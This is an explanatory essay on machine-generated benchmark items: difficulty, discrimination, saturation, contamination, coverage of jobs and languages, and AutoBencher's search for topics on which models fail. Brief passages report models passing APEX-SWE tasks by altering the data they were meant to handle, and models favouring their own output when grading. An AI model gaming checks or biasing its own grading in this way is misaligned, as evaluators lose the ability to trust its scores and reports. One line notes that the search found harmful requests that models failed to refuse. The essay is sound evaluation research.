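# Machine-written benchmark items for neglected tasks, and whether they reveal real weaknesses in language models

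## What a test item is, and how machines came to write them

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many language models to compare them. (A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text.) Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use those scores to help decide what a model is fit for. People wrote most early benchmarks by hand. Language models can now write the questions and answers, and sometimes a simulated workplace for the test, so it has become easy to make a test for a task that no benchmark covers. It is much harder to know what to conclude from a bad score on such a test.

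### One question, from writing to marking

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write and mark an entire exam. They drew 1,000 subjects from the Google Trends categories and prompted GPT-4 to write ten questions on each. One of the questions was "Which material is primarily used to manufacture semiconductor devices?"

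A question like this, together with the rule for marking it, is an *item*. The *key* is the answer recorded as correct, which here would be silicon. The *generator* is the model that writes the items, or the whole pipeline around that model, and the *test-taker* is the model being tested. Here the test-taker was Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model, which answered "Silicon" and passed.

GPT-4 then wrote a follow-up question about the advantages of silicon for this purpose. Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth. Being nonrenewable is no advantage, and oxygen is more abundant, so GPT-4 marked the answer wrong. A program can check the answer "silicon" by comparing it with a key, but the follow-up has dozens of acceptable answers, so something has to read the reply and assess it. A model that does this is called a *judge*. As judge, GPT-4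 scored each reply from one to three on accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, then gave it an overall mark out of five. When Bai and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers, GPT-4's choice matched theirs about 85% of the time.

Bai and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4 both to write the questions and to mark the answers. In a pilot, it had marked another model's answers to 100 questions from an existing benchmark, and 18 of its marks were wrong. They blamed gaps in GPT-4's knowledge and reasoned that it could answer questions it had written itself. Experts then checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions and found them all correct. This is reassuring about the marking, but it also suggests that little in the exam was hard for GPT-4. ChatGPT, the weaker model from the same company, got full marks on 99.3% of it.

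### Difficulty and discrimination

Once several test-takers have answered an item, two numbers describe it. *Difficulty* is how often they fail it. *Discrimination* is how well success on the item tracks success on the rest of the test. The usual measure of discrimination is the correlation, between −1 and 1, of the score on the item with the total score on all the other items. Suppose five models, A to E, answer four items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

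| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | −0.21 |

Items 3 and 4 are equally difficult, since three of the five models fail each. Models that pass item 3 tend to do well on the other items. Passing item 4 is no sign of a good model, because the strongest model and one of the weakest pass it while every model between them fails.

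A figure like that is a reason to reread the item, because the key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports such figures for real benchmarks. (Its "difficulty index" counts passes, so a higher value means an easier item.) Across 66 models from before November 2023 and 567 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, one item reached a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near zero or below, with some strong models failing where weaker ones passed. An item may also have low discrimination because it measures a skill that the rest of the test barely covers. Writers of items for neglected tasks are looking for exactly those skills, so a rule that discards every item with low discrimination could discard the items that reveal a real weakness.

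### Why there is demand for new items

*Saturation* sets in when the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure it with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the gap that luck alone would produce). The index is 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 items where the best model scores 92%, the index is about 0.78 if the fifth-best scores 90% and about 0.002 if it scores 80%. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above. That count depends heavily on the √n adjustment. Under the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks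 stay in the same band of the index, though their order hardly changes. If a saturated test was valid, the top models have mastered the task, but researchers who want to tell those models apart still need harder items.

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's items were in a model's training data, so the model can recite the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an extreme case. Given a few solved examples and one question, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered and then went on to write out later questions from the same test, in order, including a typo in the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions. If every reproduced item is counted as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, and it falls from first to last of four models. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might well have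 solved a problem that it also memorised, so last place is probably not its true rank either. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and paraphrased items for 47 older public models and found almost the same ranking both ways (a correlation of 0.997). The two findings are compatible, because contamination that all models share raises every score without changing the order, which changes only when one model has seen far more than its rivals. But even shared contamination undermines any claim about how much of a task a model can do, and new items are the obvious remedy.

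### From templates to language models

Educational testers faced the shortage of items decades earlier. An exam that people can sit on any day needs a large stock of questions, because candidates memorise them and pass them on. Leaked items become easier and discriminate less, according to Sommer and Arendasy's (2025) review of the field, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Having experts write items is also expensive. *Automated Item Generation*, a study of medical exams, cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per item. So in the 1970s, testers began writing templates for programs to fill in.

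*The interactive reading task* (Attali, Runge and colleagues, 2022) gives a very simple template: X + Y = ?, where X and Y can be any whole numbers from 0 to 9. From that one line, a program can generate a hundred items and compute their answer keys. A good template separates features that change the difficulty, such as the size of the numbers, from surface features that shouldn't, such as whether the question is about apples or pears. Telling them apart takes trial and error. Sommer and Arendasy report that testers commonly discard 10 to 30% of template-made items after trying them out on people. Templates suit arithmetic far better than reading comprehension, where most questions fit only one passage.

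*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought templates to the testing of language software with a tool called CheckList. To test whether a program understands negation, CheckList combined lists of negations, positive verbs and things into sentences like "I didn't love the food". The answer key marks every such sentence as a negative opinion. Google's commercial service for detecting opinions got 76.4% of them wrong, at a time when such systems looked as accurate as people on standard benchmarks. A language model already did a small part of the writing, by suggesting words for the templates' slots.

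Other researchers kept human writers but had them write items that a model got wrong. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), question writers saw a model's predictions as they worked and edited each question until the model failed but people could still answer. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) repeated this process over several rounds. A paid worker received a passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a statement to fit the label. If the model chose the wrong label and other people confirmed the worker's, the item was eligible for the test. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started again. The model used to collect the first round's items scored 0% on that round's test, because the test contained only items it had gotten wrong. A different model with the same training data for the task scored 47.6%.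 *Dynabench* (2021) made this method of collecting items available on an open web platform.

By 2022 language models were good enough to write the whole item. Attali and colleagues, at the language-learning company Duolingo, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the passages, questions and right answers for reading comprehension tests, which templates couldn't produce. To get plausible wrong answers, they had it write a second passage on a similar topic and used that passage's main idea. They automatically filtered more than 14,000 passages, took a sample, and sent 789 with full sets of questions to human reviewers, who kept 454. In nearly 200,000 practice sessions the average score was 70%, and only 6% of the items had a discrimination below 0.1. That is a decent result, but reviewers had already removed four in ten passages. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) cites two further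 studies in which people found model-written and human-written items about equally difficult.

People took the exams in all of these studies. In the GPT-4 exam of 2023, by contrast, models answered the questions, a model marked the answers, and experts looked only at samples.

### The argument for generated tests

Researchers who have a machine write tests for neglected tasks, and who then report the failures as weaknesses of the test-taker, rely on an argument with four premises:

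1. Existing benchmarks neglect important tasks.
2. Machines can write valid items for those tasks.
3. Failure on those items shows a lack of ability.
4. The generator's own limits do not shape the result.

Premise 1 is about *coverage*, the share of a stated list of tasks, jobs or languages for which a benchmark has items. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, generated their 500 artificial tasks with a program partly because existing datasets covered "an exceedingly small subset" of the tasks that people might want done. Datasets can cover a small share of all possible tasks and still cover the important ones well, so the premise needs a list and a way to judge what on it is important. If the premise is false, the generated tests may still be sound but redundant, which wastes money without leading anyone to a wrong conclusion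 about a model.

The damage is worse if premise 2 fails. A valid item asks a clear question, has the right key and belongs to the task it is meant to test. A wrong key is especially troublesome because it makes a correct answer look like the test-taker's failure, and wrong keys account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a flawless model scores 95%, and all of its apparent failures are the generator's mistakes.

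Premise 3 concerns what we can conclude from a failure. A *real weakness* is a lack of ability that shows on any fair test of the task, whoever wrote it. An *artefact* is a low or high score that comes from how the test was made. One suspected artefact is in a set of 1,000 items meant to test deduction, which ask questions such as what Emily is afraid of, given that she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds that the items group by which animal is the answer, so the models' scores differed partly because the models favoured particular animals. Bowman and Dahl (2021) say in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a clear win on a benchmark should be strong evidence of being better at the task, but that they know of no simple way to check whether a benchmark meets this standard.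 Without premise 3, a generated test shows which items a model got wrong but not what ability it lacks, and a developer who trains the model on those items may improve only its score.

Only premise 4 is peculiar to machine-written tests. A generator that works from memory can't write questions harder than it could answer itself. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) tried to overcome this limit by giving the generator reference documents that the test-takers didn't get. The generator may also know least about the tasks that benchmarks neglect, if those tasks are rare in its training data too. Self-bias also gives a model an advantage on a test it wrote or marks. If premise 4 is false, the scores partly reflect the generator, and a different generator given the same task could rank the same test-takers differently.

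## Which tasks existing benchmarks neglect

Premise 1, that existing benchmarks neglect important tasks, could mean any of four things:

- There are no items for the task. A generator then has no good examples to imitate, and researchers have no trusted test to compare its items with.
- There are too few items. A model that passes four out of five could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 28% and 99%.
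- The items are poor, perhaps because somebody translated them badly from English. More items of the same kind would only make a misleading score more precise.
- The best models have solved all the items. This is neglect only if they sample just the easy part of the task, because then the hard part still has no items.

### Jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the testing of *agents*, models that take a series of actions in a setting such as a web browser. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. O\*NET sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as management and legal work. It also lists 41 work activities that recur across jobs, such as getting information. The paper calls these activities skills.

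Many of the benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so they drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost nothing new. That left 10,288 tasks. For each one, they gave GPT-5 the instructions and the two lists, and had it pick every category that the task belonged to. They then computed

coverage = categories with at least one task ÷ all categories on the list

and got 56.5% for job families and 85.4% for skills, which is 13 of 23 and 35 of 41. Coverage of skills is higher because a single task often draws on several.

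One task is enough to cover a category. If a list had four job families, a benchmark with 999 programming tasks and one legal task would cover half of it. Coverage therefore shows which families have no tasks, but not which have too few. To find those, we need each family's share of the tasks. Computer and mathematical jobs employ 7.6% of US workers and get by far the largest share. Management gets 1.4%, although a language model counted 88% of its work as digital. Legal work gets 0.3% and is 70% digital, and architecture and engineering gets 0.7% and is 71% digital. These shares are out of 19,179, presumably because a task counts once for every family it belongs to. If so, legal work has roughly 60 entries across all 43 benchmarks. The skills tested are concentrated in getting information and working with computers, while dealing with other people, a part of most jobs, barely appears.

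Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-5's sorting. The main text and the appendix describe this check differently, but every agreement figure falls between 89% and 93%. Most disagreements were over vague tasks like "build a music recommendation system", which could count as media or as computing. With errors at that rate, the true share for legal work could easily be half or double the 0.3% reported, but it would still be tiny.

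The gaps look bigger because their list includes physical jobs, which software agents can't do, and because they left out single-question tests, which they acknowledge already cover the simpler parts of many neglected fields. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, used a list of 55 fields of digital work and included single-question tests too. They found no items for 13 of the fields in 16 well-known benchmarks, though they had a reason to look for gaps because they were introducing a benchmark that covers all 55. The academic exam MMLU alone covered 26 fields, but a multiple-choice question about contract law tests knowledge of the law, which isn't enough to draft a contract.

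Legal work is also less neglected than the 0.3% suggests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which aren't among the 43, include multi-hour tasks in corporate law, management consulting and investment banking. The best model scores 75.5% on them.

A field can also have many items that all test the same small part of it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists' work from 114 items, which test only two of the ten work activities relevant to the job. For payroll clerks, three items test one of six activities.

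Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience". Programming tasks are easy to state and a program can check the result, whereas a lawyer may need an hour to judge a contract. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of gaps. Benchmark makers also tend to be programmers, and AI companies sell coding tools, which would produce much the same pattern. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence, because they wanted to cover every field and still rejected tasks that nobody could check objectively. They give designing a role-playing game with monsters as an example of a bad task, and reproducing a particular existing game as a good one, because a program can compare the two versions. So even a field that has benchmark items may have none for its open-ended work. Generated tests are likely to have the same gap, since their answers must also be checkable.

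Whether the gaps matter depends on which tasks are important. Wang and colleagues judge importance by employment and wages. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, started from a survey of over 1,500 workers about which of their duties they would like to hand to AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from a few sectors, so they test chip design, law and quantitative trading and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. That selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would be a bad way for a government to find out whether AI can process benefit claims.

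### Languages

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues made a similar count for languages in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (October 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the details of 51 multilingual benchmarks, then checked its work by hand. The benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages, but 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset. (The text also gives the number of these languages as 48, which would be 22%.) The Oceanic languages, a large branch of the Austronesian family, are missing.

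The range of tasks is even more uneven. The ten languages with the most data have tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the least data typically have tests for one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts by sentiment or topic, and they have hardly any safety tests. A high score in one of these languages may therefore mean only that a model can translate it.

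The number of languages a benchmark covers can mislead. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covers the grammar of more than 2,600 languages, but a model could answer its questions without being able to hold a conversation in any of them.

Many of the existing items are poor. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset once and found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and the rest was partly adapted. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), machine translation is the usual way to make tests of knowledge in languages other than English. Europe and East Asia rely most on translation, while Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material because local researchers built their own datasets. A language can therefore have many items,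 mostly translated, or only a few good ones, and the two cases need different help.

Translation can lower or raise benchmark scores. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that translation errors were associated with measurably lower accuracy, even after controlling for whether the model answered the English original correctly. Such a drop comes from the translation but looks like a weakness in the language. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how items can become too easy when software translates a question separately from its answer options. Suppose the English item is "The book didn't fit in the box because ___ was too small", with the options "the book" and "the box". In Spanish, "small" has to agree in gender with the missing noun. If the translation uses the feminine form *pequeña*, only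 "the box" (*la caja*) fits, so a model can choose it from the grammar alone.

Models could avoid translation by writing benchmark items directly in the target language. But Uppadhyay and colleagues cite work in which models failed to produce meaningful text in some languages with little data, and these are the languages that most need items.

### Experts can write the missing tests

Researchers who find a gap can also pay people who do the job to write the missing tasks. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A typical task takes an expert about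 seven hours and may involve spreadsheets, slides or design files. Human reviewers checked each task at least three times, and five times on average.

How much of the economy's work does this cover? The answer depends heavily on the list:

| List | Length of list | Covered by GDPval's public tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET tasks, as counted by Patwardhan and colleagues | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |
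| Fields of digital work, Sun and colleagues | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| Job families, Wang and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Work activities, Wang and colleagues | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| Work activities, Patwardhan and colleagues | 41 | 26 | 63% |

Measured coverage is at least twice as high on the lists of a few dozen broad categories as on the list of 1,470 specific tasks. The last two rows use the same 41 activities, so comparing them roughly checks GPT-5's sorting. GPT-5 counted 24 activities and the experts' own labels gave 26, though the 24 may not all be among the 26. By Wang and colleagues' measure, none of the other 42 benchmarks covers more job families or more skills than GDPval, so experts can write broad tests.

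The main drawback is the expense. To grade a model, other professionals compare its work with the human expert's without being told which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine such comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, and each took over an hour on average, or about 2,000 hours of professional time for every model tested. They also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. It was less reliable on strong OpenAI models, and they link this to models' tendency to favour their own output. They don't give a total cost for writing the tasks, but at 30 tasks per occupation, covering all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET would take more than 30,000 tasks.

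GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to people, proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out more of the context.

Expert involvement doesn't guarantee good items. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, a model could alter the data it was supposed to handle and still pass. One task was to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests checked that the program ran and left a non-empty file in the right place, but none checked that the file contained the right users, so a list of made-up users would have passed. Hua and colleagues fixed this by adding one check.

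Models are also solving tests written by experts. In the 2025 GDPval paper, the best model matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of the public tasks. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached 83.0%. Li and colleagues argue that GDPval gives models the easier part of some jobs. Its example task for reporters is editing a story from a ready-made packet of sources, but the duty reporters most want to hand over is checking facts across sources. *JobBench* tests that duty instead, and GPT-5.4 scores 38.9% on the benchmark.

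*JobBench* also combines human and machine work. Annotators drafted the tasks, AI tools helped to expand them, and nearly half of the reference files in its harder half are synthetic. This seems a more realistic alternative to fully generated tests than having experts write everything. Experts alone can cover a few dozen valuable occupations, but they probably can't cover a thousand in hundreds of languages and then repeat the work each time models catch up.

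### Do general scores make the missing tests unnecessary?

If nobody has tested models on handling insurance claims, the gap hardly matters as long as scores on existing tests predict how well models would do. Some researchers have proposed predicting a model's performance in a language instead of building a test for it. But a general score could predict how models rank on a new task, how well each one does, or each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, and predicting one of these well doesn't imply predicting the others well.

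In *JobBench*, a model's rank on computing and mathematical work seems to predict its rank on management fairly well, but less so among the best Claude models. For eight Claude models running in Anthropic's Claude Code, the rank correlation between the two fields is 0.86 (1 would mean the same order). For six OpenAI models in Codex, it is 0.71. Both groups include old and small models, which are easy to place near the bottom. Among the five best Claude models, the correlation is only 0.40. Some of the disagreement is surely noise, because these scores come from the harder half of *JobBench*, which has 65 tasks spread over ten groups of occupations. Still, a buyer choosing between the top models would learn little about management from their programming scores.

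General scores are much worse at predicting the score a model will get on a specific task. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in Codex passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, but only 23.3% of their own set, which is similar in size and can also be attempted from the command line. They chose their tasks to be hard, so the gap doesn't show that Terminal-Bench missed a particular weakness. To estimate how many claims a model would get wrong, an insurer needs test items that resemble its actual claims, with a realistic mix of easy and hard ones.

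*Novelty* is how far a test's ranking of models departs from what earlier tests predict. Judging new tests by novelty alone can miss weaknesses they reveal. If every model were bad at insurance claims, but the models ranked in their usual order, a claims test would have no novelty, yet it would reveal a weakness that no general score could show.

Evidence is mixed on whether models are strong and weak in the same fields. In *JobBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are almost level overall, at 36.7 and 36.9, but Opus leads by nine points on administrative work and Sonnet leads by twelve on the arts. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were strong and weak in similar fields. Both did best in computational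 mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and worst in education, where they scored below 25%. If models share many of their strengths and weaknesses, we can learn something about all of them from one test of a neglected field. But somebody has to make that test first, since an overall score would not have revealed the weakness in education.

None of these comparisons settles whether the objection is right. To test it properly, researchers would need to publish predictions for a neglected task before anyone wrote the items, then compare them with the results. For now, the objection is somewhat persuasive when the aim is to rank models that differ widely in ability, but much less so when it is to find out what they can't do.

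The tasks that benchmarks neglect may not be the ones that models are worst at. Management is both neglected and the lowest-scoring field for 12 of the 14 Claude and OpenAI models above. But when Li and colleagues sorted 2,932 research papers on agents by occupation, the occupations with more papers had slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.15, which could easily be chance with 35 occupations). Papers aren't benchmarks, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the worst failures in the least-studied jobs. Finding those failures takes a separate search.

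## Searching for topics on which models fail

AutoBencher, which Li and colleagues built at Stanford in 2024, runs such a search automatically. (This is not the Li behind *JobBench*.) The user names a broad field, such as history. GPT-4 then proposes narrower topics, writes a short test on each, and uses another model's scores on those tests to propose harder topics. At the end, AutoBencher picks one topic and GPT-4 writes a longer test on it.

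### What the search looks for

Each topic starts as a short description, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". Li and colleagues formally define four properties that a topic should have.

*Salience* means importance, and each topic is classed as either salient or not. In history, economics, science and the multilingual tests, a topic is salient if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. In maths, the researchers judged salience themselves. Page views are a reasonable guide to what counts as general knowledge but a poor guide to what matters at work, because few people look up how to process an insurance claim, even if many do it for a living.

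*Difficulty* is 1 minus the highest accuracy that any model reaches, so a topic counts as easy if one model does well on it, even if all the others fail.

*Separability* is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. When all the models score about the same, a slightly different set of questions could reorder them, so AutoBencher favours topics on which their scores differ more.

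To measure *novelty*, AutoBencher uses a regression, which finds the weighted sum of earlier scores, plus a constant, that comes closest to the scores on the new topic. Then

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores

Suppose five models have taken one earlier test and now answer questions on a new topic:

| Model | Earlier test | New topic | Earlier rank | New rank |
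|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 56% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 85% | 44% | 2 | 5 |
| C | 80% | 52% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 75% | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 70% | 48% | 5 | 4 |

The best score is 56%, so difficulty is 0.44. The mean is 50%, and scores differ from it by 3.2 points on average, so separability is 0.032. The regression predicts the old order, A to E. The rank correlation between that order and the new one is 0.4, so novelty is 0.6. Nearly all of that novelty comes from B's fall from second place to last. A drop that all models share raises difficulty but not novelty, because the regression's constant absorbs it.

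By these definitions, MMLU is hard enough and separates models well, but it has little novelty because its ranking of models correlates at 0.94 with the ranking on ARC, an older set of school science questions.

AutoBencher looks for the salient topic with the highest value of

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10. The weight of 10 brings separability, which is usually a few hundredths, up to the scale of the other two. The topic in the table would score 0.6 + 0.44 + 0.32 = 1.36. AutoBencher's actual history test scores 0.39 + 0.44 + 0.42 = 1.25, while the human-made history tests score 0.46.

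### How the search runs

The search for a new test of knowledge or skill has eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the list of topics tried so far, with a test-taker's accuracy on each, and proposes five more on which accuracy should be low.
2. AutoBencher discards any that aren't salient.
3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions and keys for each remaining topic.
4. The test-taker answers them, and its accuracy goes on the list for the next round.

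Li and colleagues call this *adaptive search*. The search uses only accuracy, because measuring novelty and separability requires answers from every model, which would be expensive to collect in each round. At the end, AutoBencher uses answers from all the models to compute the full score for up to 40 topics and keeps the best topic. A run costs about $15, most of it spent on writing questions.

For history, economics and science, GPT-4 writes questions from Wikipedia articles that only it sees. Each question has to make sense without the article, and the article has to support the answer. For maths, GPT-4 writes Python code with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer. For other languages, it writes the item in English and a model translates it.

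The documents are essential. When Li and colleagues removed them, difficulty fell to 0.0, meaning at least one model answered everything correctly. With the documents, ChatGPT, which had little difficulty with the GPT-4 exam of 2023, scored only about 60%. But a document also makes it easy to write a question that is hard only because it is obscure. An article on an important topic contains many details that hardly anyone needs to know, and the salience rule applies only to the topic, not to the question. Paid workers rated the questions, on average, about as important as MMLU's, which is some reassurance, though MMLU also contains trivia.

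### Comparison with human-made tests

Li and colleagues gave the tests to 17 models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. The models had to answer without first reasoning step by step. This especially matters in maths, where a model may get a calculation wrong only because it couldn't work through the steps. The human-made tests were 15 MMLU subjects, seven sets of maths problems, and XOR QA, which has questions in seven languages.

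The "no feedback" rows in the table below are for a version of AutoBencher in which GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing any scores. This version still kept the best topic at the end. The last column combines the other three using the weights above.

| Field | Test | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Human-made | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.103 | 0.46 |
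| History | No feedback | 0.24 | 0.037 | 0.257 | 0.87 |
| History | AutoBencher | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.440 | 1.25 |
| Economics | Human-made | 0.13 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.30 |
| Economics | No feedback | 0.34 | 0.021 | 0.206 | 0.76 |
| Economics | AutoBencher | 0.43 | 0.026 | 0.321 | 1.01 |
| Science | Human-made | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.82 |
| Science | No feedback | 0.35 | 0.024 | 0.144 | 0.73 |
| Science | AutoBencher | 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.475 | 1.18 |
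| Multilingual | Human-made | 0.24 | 0.043 | 0.606 | 1.28 |
| Multilingual | AutoBencher | 0.57 | 0.047 | 0.113 | 1.15 |
| Maths | Human-made | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.386 | 2.41 |
| Maths | AutoBencher | 0.84 | 0.122 | 0.514 | 2.57 |

Li and colleagues write that AutoBencher improves on the human-made tests on all three measures in every field, but their own figures show two exceptions. The multilingual test is far easier than the human-made one (0.113 against 0.606), and the maths test separates models less well (0.122 against 0.178). They also write that the version without feedback beats the human-made tests on every measure, but its science test is much easier than the human-made one (0.144 against 0.400).

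The multilingual figure is the most puzzling, because it would mean the search ended with a lower combined score than the test it was meant to beat. Perhaps someone swapped the two difficulty figures, or perhaps XOR QA was harder, since its questions are difficult to answer without looking anything up. Until someone reruns the experiment, AutoBencher's results are weak evidence that it can find failures in other languages, where benchmarks have some of their largest gaps.

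The main results don't depend on these figures. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation 27 points lower than for human-made tests, difficulty 22 points higher and separability one point higher. These differences match the averages for history, economics and science alone.

The ablation shows that feedback mainly makes the tests harder, raising difficulty from 0.257 to 0.440 in history and from 0.144 to 0.475 in science. Most of the gain in novelty occurs without feedback (0.19 of 0.34 in history, 0.21 of 0.30 in economics and 0.13 of 0.17 in science). Some of that novelty probably comes from comparing narrow topics with broad ones, since an MMLU subject averages over many topics and smooths out a model's odd gaps, while a test on one topic doesn't. Keeping the most extreme of up to 40 topics also exaggerates the gaps, even if every item is sound.

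The same method can search for harmful requests that models fail to refuse. Models gave harmful responses 38% of the time to the requests it found, compared with 28% for those in HarmBench, an established safety test.

### Wrong keys would raise the score

Suppose that GPT-4 had written meaningless keys. No model could match them except by luck, so difficulty would be close to 1. Luck would also decide the order of the models, so novelty could be close to 1 as well. Separability would be near zero. The combined score could therefore reach about 2, well above the 1.25 of the real history test. (It would usually be somewhat lower, because a regression on only 17 models finds accidental patterns even in noise.)

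The formula does not penalise wrong answer keys. If two topics are equally important, the search will tend to select the one on which GPT-4 writes more wrong answers into the key. AutoBencher's findings therefore depend on the keys being right, and the documents and Python code are the main protection against errors.

Li and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, check the answer keys. The workers found errors in about 5% of items overall (3% in maths and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science). Human-made datasets have error rates of 1 to 5%, so the rates in history and science are slightly worse than usual, but they are still far too low to explain the results. In history, the best model lost 44 points, and wrong keys could account for at most about 7 of them.

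But more than 5% of the sample questions in the paper, which Li and colleagues say they drew at random, look faulty. One of the two from the test on the Permian extinction, the most severe in Earth's history, asks, "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?" The key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The question is garbled and was presumably meant to ask how far below normal the ratio is. The other asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals, during the extinction. The key describes a wave of ammonoid extinctions ten million years before the main event, so a model that correctly described what happened to them during the event wouldn't match it.

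If only 7.2% of the science items were faulty, two items drawn at random would both be faulty about once in 200 tries. The workers may have used a looser standard, perhaps checking that the answer key was true but not that it answered the question.

Both sample questions from the test on Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, have several good answers. One asks for a byproduct of Ford raising his workers' wages. The expected answer is that they could afford to become customers, but "fewer workers quit" is just as good. GPT-4 wrote the questions and marked the answers, so the score depends on how readily it accepted answers that differed from its key.

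The maths samples, by contrast, have correct answer keys but don't fit their topic, "probability of two dependent events". The events in both samples are independent. One is about the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails. A developer who read that models were bad at dependent events might train them on the wrong skill.

### Did Gemini Pro really know less about Fordism?

Gemini Pro, then one of Google's leading models, ranked sixth on average on the human-made economics tests. It ranked 16th out of 17 on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to second. Gemini Pro fell seven places on the Permian extinction, and Claude 2.0 fell four. Gemini Pro also fell from sixth to 16th on secret societies, a history topic, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from seventh to third. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini Pro has gaps in its knowledge of Fordism and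 the Permian extinction.

To check whether GPT-4's questions were responsible for the results, Li and colleagues had people write their own questions on the topics the search had found. On these questions, Gemini Pro ranked 15th in economics, almost exactly the same as on GPT-4's questions. In science it ranked fifth, compared with 14th on GPT-4's questions. The human-written questions therefore reproduced the Fordism result but not the Permian one, as one would expect from the faulty samples.

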